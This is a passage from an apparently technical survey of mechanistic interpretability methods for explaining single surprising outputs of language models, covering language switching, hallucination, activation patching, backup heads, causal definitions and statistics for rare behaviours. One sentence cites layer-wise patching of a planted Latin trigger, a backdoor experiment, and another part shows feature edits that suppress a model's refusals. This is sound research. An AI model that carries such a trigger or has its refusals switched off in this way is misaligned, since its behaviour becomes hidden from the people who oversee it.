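The evidence from training is stronger. From the early signs of Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. On data like this, the only way to predict the language of the reply is to notice small signs that the prompt is a translation, so training would have rewarded the model for looking for those signs and replying in the original language.

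Anthropic's summary says that this data caused the switching, while the research paper says only that the data corroborated the hypothesis. Neither describes retraining the model without the faulty examples, and OpenAI's account of the goblins doesn't describe a test like that either.

### Slipping out of the right language

Other studies look at models that switch language partway through a response. *SASFT* (2025) measured unexpected switches to Chinese in five models from the Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3 families. The prompts came from six multilingual benchmarks and called for answers without Chinese. Switching occurred across the families and was more common in Thai and Arabic than in the other languages.

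At these switches, the sparse autoencoder features for the new language had unusually high pre-activation values (their values before the threshold that decides whether a feature is active). *SASFT* fine-tunes the model to keep those values in a normal range. In tests on five models and three languages, this reduced unexpected switching by more than half compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and in one case eliminated it.

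The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning matters because any further training on clean text might reduce switching. The result suggests that the language features, or something closely tied to them, help produce the switches. But fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and the new weights could prevent a switch in a way that has little to do with what originally caused it. Turning down one feature in the unmodified model just before a switch would give more direct evidence about what caused that switch.

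*How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* (ICML 2026) describes two interacting processes. One tracks the intended language, and the other represents the meaning of the response in a form shared across several languages. Unintended switching tends to happen when the second process becomes too influential and weakens control over the language. The study identified small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and fine-tuning only a very small set of language-related neurons reduced the switching.

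That repair is much more targeted than retraining the whole model, so it is fairly good evidence that those neurons affect the output language. It is weaker evidence that the meaning process became too strong, because strengthening the control over language could work even if that control had been too weak from the start. Similarly, strengthening reliable heads fixed the parentheses without showing what had gone wrong. A more direct test would be to strengthen only the meaning process in a response that normally stays in one language.

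Nie, Schmid and Schuetze, in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined the exact positions where the output switches language. Tuned lens readings suggested that the switches arise in the final layers, where the model failed to shift to the intended language. They compared the model with a version tuned on many languages to find the neurons that mattered most. Editing a small number of these neurons substantially reduced the confusion and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

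A third option is to intervene on features. *Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* compares three ways of finding the transcoder features that control language: by how strongly they are active, by how often they are active, or by descriptions written by a language model. It tests the selected features by intervening on them in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, across seven languages.

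These findings may not carry over to the Russian reply. Opus 4.6 seems to have inferred the wrong target language before it began to answer, and nothing suggests that it lost control of its language, so repairing its final layers might not have helped. The layer-by-layer patching that Kulumba and colleagues used on the planted Latin trigger is a better guide for studying a single slip in the middle of a response. One could use it on an accidental switch, given a similar response that stayed in the right language up to the same point.

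### When recognising a name turns off a refusal

An invented fact needs two explanations, one for why the model produced an answer instead of "I don't know" and one for why it produced that particular wrong answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* proposes a mechanism for the first.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, it said it couldn't find such a person. Their attribution graphs suggested that refusal is the default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever the model responds as an assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model recognises a name, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers.

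The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he didn't write. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. A positive total favors refusal.

| Name | Default push to refuse | Effect of the name | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | +3 | −5 | −2 | Correct answer |
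| Michael Batkin | +3 | +1 | +4 | Refusal |
| Andrej Karpathy | +3 | −4 | −1 | Invented answer |

The mechanism responds to Jordan and Karpathy in the same way because it depends on how familiar the name is, not on whether the model can retrieve a fact about that person.

The researchers tested the account by changing features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, or suppressed the features for unfamiliar names, the model stopped refusing and invented a sport, often chess. This is much better evidence than the readings in the seahorse and Russian cases, because the interventions produced the predicted kind of error in a prompt that normally doesn't cause it. In patching terms, either change is sufficient to turn a refusal into an invented answer.

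As in the other feature experiments, the changes to the features can be larger than any that occur naturally, so they are limited evidence about ordinary errors. A closer test of a real mistake, such as the one about Karpathy, would be to set the "known answer" features to the values they have for an unfamiliar name and see whether the model then refuses.

The researchers say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. The account therefore shows one way a model can come to invent a fact, but not how many invented facts arise this way.

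It also doesn't explain why the model named that particular wrong paper. The foil for the decision to answer is the first word of a refusal, such as "I". Explaining the choice of paper would require another title as the foil, and the features that suppress refusal should support both titles about equally.

### Patching between right and wrong answers to one prompt

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) uses the same prompt for both runs, which avoids having to find a comparison prompt. This works because a model can answer a prompt correctly once and invent something the next time. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, continued "The capital of Myanmar is a city called" with the right city, Naypyidaw, in 3 of 20 samples and with Yangon, the former capital, in the other 17.

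Akarlar took 20 samples for each of 61 prompts and searched them for words that marked a right or a wrong answer. A prompt qualified for the experiment if it produced at least two answers of each kind, and 27 did. Most prompts with a false premise qualified, such as one that begins "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe". Prompts about invented people, places or theories usually produced more one-sided answers. Across 22 of them, about 9% of the samples counted as correct. This model seems to have had little of the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

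For any one prompt, the right and wrong runs are identical until the model samples its first token. Akarlar therefore patched the residual stream at that token's position, one layer at a time, and let the model continue. Akarlar ran 24 trials per layer, three for each of eight prompts, patching from right runs into wrong ones and the reverse, and used controls to test whether any other change to a wrong run would correct it as often.

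| Run | Activation inserted | Outcome counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | From a correct run, best layer (24) | Correct | 33.3% |
| Wrong | From a correct run, average over layers | Correct | 16.0% |
| Wrong | From a correct run on a different prompt | Correct | 12.5% |
| Wrong | From another wrong run on the same prompt | Correct | 12.5% |
| New sample | None | Correct | 10.4% |
| Correct | From a wrong run, best layer (20) | Wrong | 87.5% |
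| Correct | From a wrong run, average over layers | Wrong | 68.5% |

Corrupting a correct answer was thus about four times as easy as correcting a wrong one, averaged over the layers. Akarlar explains this by comparing a hallucination to an attractor, a state that draws in nearby states and is hard to leave. Consistent with this, patching layer 20 for four tokens in a row corrected 33.3% of wrong answers, compared with 12.5% for a single token.

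The asymmetry may have a simpler explanation, which is that almost any disturbance made the model drift towards a wrong answer. An ordinary new sample on these prompts was correct only 10.4% of the time. All the controls in the table concern correction. A control for corruption would insert an activation from another correct run, or change nothing, and count how often the rest of the answer went wrong. Akarlar compares the corruption rate with the 10.4% baseline, but that figure counts correct answers, so it doesn't measure how many wrong answers to expect without the patch.

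The results for particular layers are also uncertain. Akarlar tested 28 layers and reported the best one for each direction. If every layer had a true correction rate of 16% and trials were independent, at least one layer would still reach 33.3% in more than half of such experiments. The difference between the best layer and the baseline has a p-value of 0.025, but this doesn't account for choosing the best of 28 layers. Akarlar describes the best-layer results as exploratory.

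The paper's results vary between experiments, even for the same patch. Three experiments patched only the first generated token at layer 20, and their correction rates were 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2%. The corruption rate for that patch was 87.5% in the search over layers but 58.3% in the experiment with longer patches. Corruption was still clearly more frequent than correction despite this variation, but there is little evidence that layer 20 or layer 24 has a special role.

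Akarlar also tested a single "hallucination direction". A classifier based on it distinguished correct from incorrect runs with about 80% accuracy. But removing the direction during generation didn't prevent hallucinations, and the signal returned within two or three tokens. The direction may have been a by-product of the error, or the model may have had other copies of the same information.

Another probe read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had generated anything. Its predictions of how often each prompt would lead to a hallucination had a correlation of 0.78 with the actual rates, mostly because it could tell types of prompt apart. It hardly predicted which prompts of a given type were riskier. The correlation was −0.05 among prompts about invented things and −0.20 among those with a false premise.

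Even with better statistics, comparing the "Naypyidaw" and "Yangon" runs couldn't explain why "Yangon" was more likely, because only the random draw decided between them. As Akarlar acknowledges, the patches measure what follows from the first token. To explain the preference for "Yangon", a researcher would need to use a different prompt, perhaps one about a country whose largest city is also its capital, and patch at the last word before the answer.

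## Why can patching miss a cause or name a false one?

Patching one component at a time can miss a cause when another component does the same job. In a variant of the cabinet example, suppose two heads, H3 and H4, each send a later MLP a signal that the noun is singular, and either signal alone drives that MLP almost to its limit. Copying H3's output from the "cabinets" run moves the logit difference from +0.8 only to +0.7, about 3% of the gap, and copying H4's has the same effect. Copying both moves it to −0.8, which closes 50% of the gap and makes "are" the more likely verb. A researcher who ranked heads by their separate scores would probably discard both.

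The opposite error also happens. A patch can change the prediction through a part of the model that did nothing in the original run.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Heimersheim and Nanda compare such redundancy to an OR-gate, which stays on as long as either input is on. In the best-known case, from 2022, Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers in GPT-2 small and found that other heads took over their function. Later work found that removing a whole layer can make later layers compensate, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the compensation in that work was about 70%, so the removed part still showed about 30% of its effect, much more than H3 does.

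Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well the name movers are hidden. The right name's lead over the wrong one was 2.57, and setting all three heads to zero changed it by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

But some of the heads known as backups work all the time, while others help mainly when the name movers are disabled. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that three of the four backups most like name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Another backup's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were disabled, and yet another switched from hurting the right answer (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24).

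### What "would it have happened anyway?" gets wrong

Philosophers who study actual causation, the causes of single events, have long known that the obvious test, whether the event would have happened without the suspected cause, fails in such cases. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has the same problem because patching applies the same test to a component.

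The test fails in two ways. In overdetermination, two causes operate at once and either would have been enough. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a house that burns down after a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike. In preemption, one cause prevents another from taking effect. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at the same bottle, and Suzy's arrives just before Billy's and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle.

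Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, offers a definition that handles both. A set of facts $X$ is a cause of an outcome if:

1. $X$ and the outcome both actually occurred.
2. For some set of other variables $W$ (possibly empty), holding $W$ at its actual values and changing $X$ prevents the outcome.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

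Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar choice of $W$ makes Billy's throw a cause.

For the cabinet prompt, the outcome is that the model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". The first column of numbers below shows the example as described, with both heads active. In the second, H4 is a true backup, active only when H3 is disabled.

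| Patch to the anomalous run | Both heads active | H4 silent until H3 fails |
|---|---|---|
| H3 alone | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| H4 alone | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| H3 and H4 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| H3, with H4 held at its anomalous value | +0.7 | −0.8 |

When both heads are active, they are the cause only as a pair. When H4 is a silent backup, H3 alone is the cause, because patching H3 flips the verb if H4 is held silent. You can tell the two situations apart from the last row, but not from the first or third. Correcting H3 alone repairs neither model, even though H3 alone produced the error in the second.

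Whether something counts as a cause depends on which variables the researcher includes. Halpern shows that adding variables for how a fire started can turn two parts of one cause into two separate causes. Analyzing a model's neurons could therefore give a different answer from analyzing its attention heads.

Other causes are contributory, meaning they matter only in combination. Suppose three heads each add 0.5 to the score of "is". Removing one leaves "is" ahead by 0.3, so the verb stays wrong, while removing any two puts it behind by 0.2. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a family of definitions that fits this case, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set that is sufficient for the outcome. Each of the three heads qualifies because any two are enough to keep "is" ahead, but one alone is not.

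Someone who only counted flipped tokens would miss all three heads, but the logit difference shows that each has an effect of 0.5. The logit difference doesn't help with H3 and H4, whose separate effects are tiny on any scale. Mueller makes this point in reply to the objection that neural networks escape the philosophers' puzzles because they are continuous. Mueller also noted in 2024 that researchers had documented preemption in language models but not yet simultaneous overdetermination.

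### Finding the second head

Testing every pair of heads would find both H3 and H4, but Llama-3.1-8B has 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Mueller recommends patching in both directions, which takes far less compute. If the two heads' effect adds to everything else, copying H3's anomalous output into the "cabinets" run raises the difference from −2.4 to −0.9, or 47% of the gap. H4 gets the same score, so one extra sweep finds both.

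*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classifies connections by whether they appear with noising, denoising or both. Connections that appear only with denoising belong to OR-gates, those that appear only with noising belong to AND-gates, and those that appear with both are additive. The two directions need comparable cut-offs, because otherwise additive connections are misclassified.

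The two scores can differ greatly in practice. In GPT-2 small, one name mover scored 2.575 with denoising, the highest of any head, but only 0.294 with noising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the noising score equals the denoising score plus an interaction term, which measures how much the head's effect depends on the rest of the model. The term was −2.281 for this name mover and would be 0.1 − 1.5 = −1.4 for H3.

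The interaction tends to shrink when the two prompts are close. On verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differed by one word, the two directions ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. On the name task in GPT-2 medium, with all the names replaced, the correlation was 0.15. This favors edits like "cabinets", but one redundant pair could still go unnoticed despite a high correlation across all heads. A narrow edit also can't reveal the effect of anything it leaves unchanged. When the researchers only swapped the names, four heads that help detect the repeated name fell out of the top 26.

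Denoising can't find a silent backup, because it copies the head's output from a run in which the head was silent. The researcher has to disable H3 first and then repeat the sweep. Gong and colleagues do this systematically, ranking each head by how much its effect grows once a known set of heads is disabled. For the name movers, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The computation grows in proportion to the number of heads, not the number of pairs, but the researcher must already know which heads to disable.

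Another remedy applies the last row of the table to real models. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch a set of heads while pinning some later heads at their values from the original run, and average over many choices of both sets. In GPT-2 small, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74 with ordinary patching, reversing their roles. With pinning, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

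Pinning doesn't always help. Pinning every eligible head while training a circuit-search method made the results worse on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it made the circuits more specific to their task but less complete. These scores are averages over prompts, so to study one surprising token, the researcher would pin the suspected backup by hand on that prompt.

Joint patches also need care because adding components can shrink the effect. In the other Vaidyanathan paper, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the name circuit lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads raised the right name's lead when the circuit was intact and lowered it when the circuit was disabled. Their effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing, so researchers need to specify that when they report it.

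### Causes that vanish along the way

Even without a backup, a component can affect the next step and leave the output unchanged. Mueller uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking saved him, but the boulder didn't cause him to survive. The example shows that one event can cause a second, and the second a third, without the first causing the third. Mueller expects this problem to be common in networks because information usually has many routes around any one component.

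A researcher who keeps only components that change the logits may then find a feature with no apparent origin. This happened in Pythia-70M, a very small model, with a feature that helps continue numbered lists. Mueller traced the feature's origin by measuring how each patch affected the feature's own activation instead of the logits. This revealed a chain from features for particular numbers, to features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. In the cabinet example, a researcher could likewise measure what changes H2's attention to "keys". This method produces a larger graph, and some of it is irrelevant to the output, such as the features for numbers inside citations in Mueller's graph.

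### States the model never produces

Patching H3 alone gives later layers a plural signal from one head and a singular signal from another. Real sentences may never produce that combination, and if so, the result may reflect how the model responds to unfamiliar input more than what H3 normally does. Patching several heads at once, or holding some of them fixed, can help find missed causes, but it increases this risk because it can create even more unusual combinations.

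In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output can harm a model's predictions. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model process the prompt as if it were a different one or puts the model in a state it never encountered in training. To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with a constant chosen to damage the predictions least, on average, over many prompts.

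For the median component on the name task, replacing the output with the best constant did 11% as much damage as setting it to zero, 33% as much as using its average, and 18% as much as using its value on a random other prompt. Most of the damage these three methods measured therefore did not come from lost information. Replacement values from closely matched prompts did much better, since the best constant did 89% as much damage as they did.

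This supports using matched prompts, but the constant is of little use for a single output. Optimising it on the cabinet prompt alone would just select the value the component already had, so every component would appear to do nothing.

### Directions that only look like causes

Patching only one direction within an activation can produce a subtler false positive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can change the output as expected by switching on a pathway that was dormant in both runs.

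To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one replaces only the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a + (v\cdot a' - v\cdot a)\,v$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the anomalous run and $a'$ the one in the comparison run. Suppose the activation has two entries. The first differs between the prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second could change the verb, but it is zero in both runs.

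| | Entry that nothing reads | Entry that affects the verb |
|---|---|---|
| "cabinet" run | 0 | 0 |
| "cabinets" run | 4 | 0 |
| "cabinet" run, patched along the diagonal | 2 | 2 |

The diagonal direction, $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$, mixes the two entries. Patching along it writes half of the difference in the first entry into the second, which changes the verb. Copying the whole activation would have given (4, 0) and left the verb unchanged.

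This can happen in MLPs because many directions inside them have no effect on the layer's output. In GPT-2 small, the expanded vector inside an MLP has 3,072 entries and the output has only 768, so at least 2,304 independent directions have no effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda used an optimiser to search for a direction whose patch changed the predicted name, and it found one in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the name circuit. They found a similar effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing a layer that doesn't store it. They also found a direction in the residual stream that passed further tests, so the method can succeed.

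In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation. They argued that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the reported cases were artifacts of the training and evaluation set-up. Makelov and colleagues mention another possible interpretation, that the layer contains two real pathways that normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely to be so common.

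Some of this dispute doesn't matter when explaining a single surprising token, because an entry with the same value in both runs can't account for the difference between them, even if changing it would flip the verb. One check is to patch the whole component and see whether the effect remains. Another is to remove the part of the direction that later layers ignore and patch along what is left, which in the example has no effect. Neither check is conclusive, because a whole-component patch can also show no effect when two real pathways cancel, and an optimised direction may include an ignored part by accident.

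### Relays and unrelated donors

A component can also have a high score just because it passes information on. In the cabinet prompt, patching the embedding of "cabinet" closes the whole gap, but later components determine the verb. Patching a late head that copies a finished answer to the output also changes the prediction, but it doesn't show where the model computed that answer.

Changing the donor, the run that supplies the patched values, helps show what a component carries. Wessel tested this with the three-token patterns, using prompts with a single example. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the heads that carry the rule raised accuracy on "repeat the first token" from 60% to 83%. Accuracy also reached 83% when the donor had the same rule but entirely different tokens. If the heads had merely passed on the donor's answer, they would have supplied the wrong token. In Gemma 2-2B, the donor with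 different tokens produced only 69% of the matched donor's effect, so the heads there seem to carry some information about particular tokens too.

If H3 and H4 carry grammatical number, patching in their outputs from a sentence about "windows" should work nearly as well as patching in those from "cabinets", while outputs from a sentence about a single window should have little effect. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because an unrelated sentence may also put the heads in a state that doesn't fit the rest of the run.

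### What any network, or any patch, would show

Some procedures give plausible results even when there is nothing to find. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2018 study of image classifiers in which a popular kind of heat map meant to show which pixels drove a decision was insensitive to whether the network had been trained. Patching can have the same problem. A transformer with random weights also gives slightly different logits after "cabinet" and "cabinets", and a sweep over its heads will always rank one first. Dividing by the gap between the runs makes the scores look meaningful however small that gap is.

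A useful check is therefore to run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The trained model should have a much larger gap than the copy, and the same heads should matter when "drawer" replaces "cabinet". Passing the random-weights test shows only that the result depends on training, because a wrong account of the trained model can pass it too.

Controls within the trained model are more demanding. Random heads are the usual control, but they are easy to beat because most heads do nothing on a given task. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Disabling these sets didn't reveal the backups. A backup outranked another head only about 40% of the time, worse than chance. When the intervention adds a vector, the equivalent control adds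 a random vector of the same length. Wessel took a vector computed from runs with ten examples and added it to runs with none, which raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. With random vectors, accuracy was 0.5%.

The last control is to measure what else a patch changes. *Slaying the Hydra* scores a circuit by how much removing it harms the target task, minus the average harm to other tasks. On four of five tasks in Qwen3-1.7B, removing the circuits found by one version of EAP-IG harmed the target task about as much as removing those found by the best methods. But on three tasks the EAP-IG circuits had negative scores, which means that removing them harmed the other tasks more, on average, than the target. This was partly because the same heads kept appearing in circuits for different tasks.

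On the cabinet prompt, the researcher can compare the scores of "in", "were" and other plausible tokens before and after patching H3 and H4. If only the scores of "is" and "are" change much, general damage probably doesn't explain the change. If many scores change, the heads may still be a cause of the error, because a head that helps with many predictions can also cause this one.

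## Does an explanation of one output hold for a rare behaviour?

A correct explanation of one output may cover only a small part of a behaviour. Suppose a model writes "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", and an experiment shows that the "singular noun nearby" feature caused the error, because setting it to its value from the "cabinets" run makes the model write "are". The model's other agreement errors may have different causes.

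A cause that is present in every error may not explain why errors are rare. Suppose the model picks the wrong verb on 1 prompt in 100,000, and the feature is active on 1 in 100. If every error needs the feature, then 1 in 1,000 prompts that activate the feature leads to an error. Something else must distinguish that prompt from the other 999, and studying the error alone won't reveal it.

### What ten cases can show

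A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000 produces about 10 cases in a million random samples, though 5 or 15 would be unremarkable. Say that an explanation holds for a case if the intervention it proposes removes the surprising token. Suppose it holds in all ten. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of ten successes in a row is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

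So the explanation could still fail in about a quarter of all cases. Lowering the bound takes many more samples.

| Cases, all explained | Upper bound on the failure rate | Random samples needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 million |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 million |
| 299 | 1% | 29.9 million |

A single failure among the ten raises the bound from 26% to 39%. These figures assume that the cases are independent, so ten near-copies of one prompt count for little more than one. The researcher must also have settled on the explanation before looking at the ten cases, because cases that helped shape it would be expected to agree with it.

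Searching through many components can also produce false positives. Patching one head on one prompt measures the effect on that prompt without sampling error, but a claim that the head matters for the behaviour in general can be wrong by chance. Suppose 1,000 components are irrelevant to the behaviour, and the test counts a component as relevant if its effect is larger than 95% of those produced by harmless edits. About 50 of the 1,000 will pass by chance.

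The usual correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.005%. Ten cases can't meet that threshold if the researcher looks only at the direction of each effect. An irrelevant component that is equally likely to raise or lower the logit difference has a 1 in 1,024 chance, or about 0.1%, of lowering it in all ten cases. Meeting the corrected threshold takes 15 cases. Choosing five candidates using one case and testing only those on the others takes much less work. The threshold is then 1%, which a candidate meets if it lowers the logit difference in all of seven new cases.

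### Do other prompts use the same circuit?

How well an explanation of one output applies to others depends on how much circuits differ between prompts. In their paper on variance in circuit discovery, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

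The circuits that explain a model's predictions for two sentences can have few connections in common. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 connections, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent", which could continue with "likes", had 754. They shared only 164, a Jaccard index of 0.126.

The researchers then tested each circuit on the other sentence. The table shows the probability of the correct verb form minus the probability of the wrong form.

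| Sentence | Full model | Its own circuit | The other sentence's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senators like to watch television shows and | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| The teachers the parent | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The circuit from the first sentence reversed the prediction on the second, although the circuit from the second worked fairly well on the first. Two sentences can therefore test the same rule of grammar and still need different explanations. Wu and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen. An explanation of "The keys to the cabinet" will probably hold for "The keys to the drawer", since circuits within one template are usually very similar, but it is much less likely to hold for "The keys the cabinet".

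They also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights would reuse one circuit across templates. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks. The models may just have been using the same components for more purposes.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a single connection's effect varies across prompts for the same task. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the effect was often close to half its mean. A connection with an average effect of 0.4 might therefore have an effect of 0.2 on one prompt and 0.6 on the next. With gradient estimates, which add their own error, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

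These differences also appear in circuits built from averages. Méloux and colleagues repeatedly resampled the original prompts with replacement and reran the whole search each time. The resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Paraphrasing the prompts gave an average of 0.80.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that wording changes the circuit, because the two papers made different comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual sentences. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over a whole dataset, which can stay much the same even if the sentences in it use different circuits. They also didn't paraphrase the agreement sentences, where the split between templates was clear.

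Some of the instability arises because the circuits are small. In one set of tests on a small Llama model, the circuits had between 3 and 33 connections. Two circuits of six connections that share four have a Jaccard index of only 0.5, so a few borderline connections can change the index a lot. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets. For a behaviour with ten known cases, the resampled datasets would mostly repeat the same few prompts, so passing this test would be weak evidence of stability.

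### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

A high faithfulness score doesn't show that all the cases have the same cause. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one dataset. One task was addition, and the other was to say what was in one of several boxes, given a list of their contents. They compared circuits containing the top 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

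| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did well on both tasks, but it was mostly a combination of the box circuit and the addition circuit. Of its connections, 55% appeared only in the box circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit and 28% in both. A researcher who believed that the dataset contained a single task could not have learned otherwise from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

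The same problem can occur within a task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

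Averaging over prompts is especially risky for a rare behaviour. Suppose one connection has an effect of 2.0 on the 1% of prompts that trigger an anomaly and no effect elsewhere. Its average effect is 0.02, so it ranks below a connection with an effect of 0.05 on every prompt. The researcher should analyse the anomalous cases separately instead of adding them to a large dataset.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores before looking for circuits. For all seven pairs of variants that transferred in neither direction, this separated most examples of the two variants. In four of those pairs, the circuit found on each group clearly worked on a different variant. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently more informative than a random split. Ten anomalous prompts are too few for reliable clustering, but comparing their attribution scores might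 show, for example, that seven depend on one set of heads and three on another.

### When an extreme score is harmless

Faithfulness can also vary widely from prompt to prompt, even when each prompt has its own circuit. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1. In GPT-2 small, most sentences from one template had low scores, but one scored about 20. That sentence scored 0.27 with a circuit of only 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit, although adding connections ought to make a circuit more faithful.

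They argue that such scores are largely benign because they come from dividing by a very small number. Suppose a circuit misses the full model's logit difference by 0.3. Its unfaithfulness is 0.09 if the gap between the two runs is 3.2, as in the cabinet example, but 15 if the gap is 0.02. The data fit this explanation, since sentences with small gaps tended to have the worst scores even though their misses tended to be smaller in absolute terms. For a set of prompts, Wu and colleagues recommend adding up the gaps before dividing, so that sentences with tiny gaps can't dominate the result.

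Their argument is a convincing defence of the circuits, but someone explaining a surprising token also needs to know whether the miss is large enough to change the prediction. A miss of 0.3 logits can overturn a lead of 0.2 but not one of 0.8, so the miss is worth reporting in logits alongside the faithfulness score.

### Features for rare inputs

Another weakness of attribution graphs for rare behaviours is that the dictionary of features may not include the one that matters. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) explains this mathematically. Averaging over the training data multiplies a feature's update by $\rho$, the probability that the feature is active. For the same error, a feature active on one token in 10 million therefore gets an average update 10,000 times smaller than one active on one token in 1,000. The paper proposes a training rule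 that divides out this factor.

Larger dictionaries recover rarer concepts, but not necessarily reliably. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether repeated training runs produce the same features, found that more frequent features were more reproducible, and that this relationship depended on dictionary size. It also reports that an autoencoder that can use too few features at once either merges several real features into one or leaves some out. Merging is arguably worse for someone tracing an anomaly, because the merged feature may get a label that fits its common meaning and hides the rare one, whereas a missing feature visibly enlarges the error node.

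Measuring coverage is hard because nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model. The 2026 paper on natural gradient flow therefore uses artificial data made from 16,384 known features. It gives the autoencoder exactly one slot per feature and scores how well the autoencoder detects the rarest quarter of the features. This test can compare training methods, but it can't show whether a given dictionary for Claude or Llama has the feature needed to explain a particular anomaly.

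A practical check is to compare how much error nodes contribute on the anomalous prompts and on similar ordinary prompts. If they account for 40% of the influence on the surprising token but 15% on ordinary ones, the dictionary probably lacks something relevant. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders to represent rare concepts in a particular domain. This could help if the anomaly belongs to a recognisable domain, such as medical abbreviations. If there are only ten known cases and no such domain, there is little data to train an autoencoder on. Patching heads or whole activations avoids this problem because it needs no dictionary.

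### Evidence that mechanisms carry over

Other results suggest that knowing a mechanism can help predict what a model does on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly after changes to the prompt that shouldn't affect the task, such as typos or a different language.

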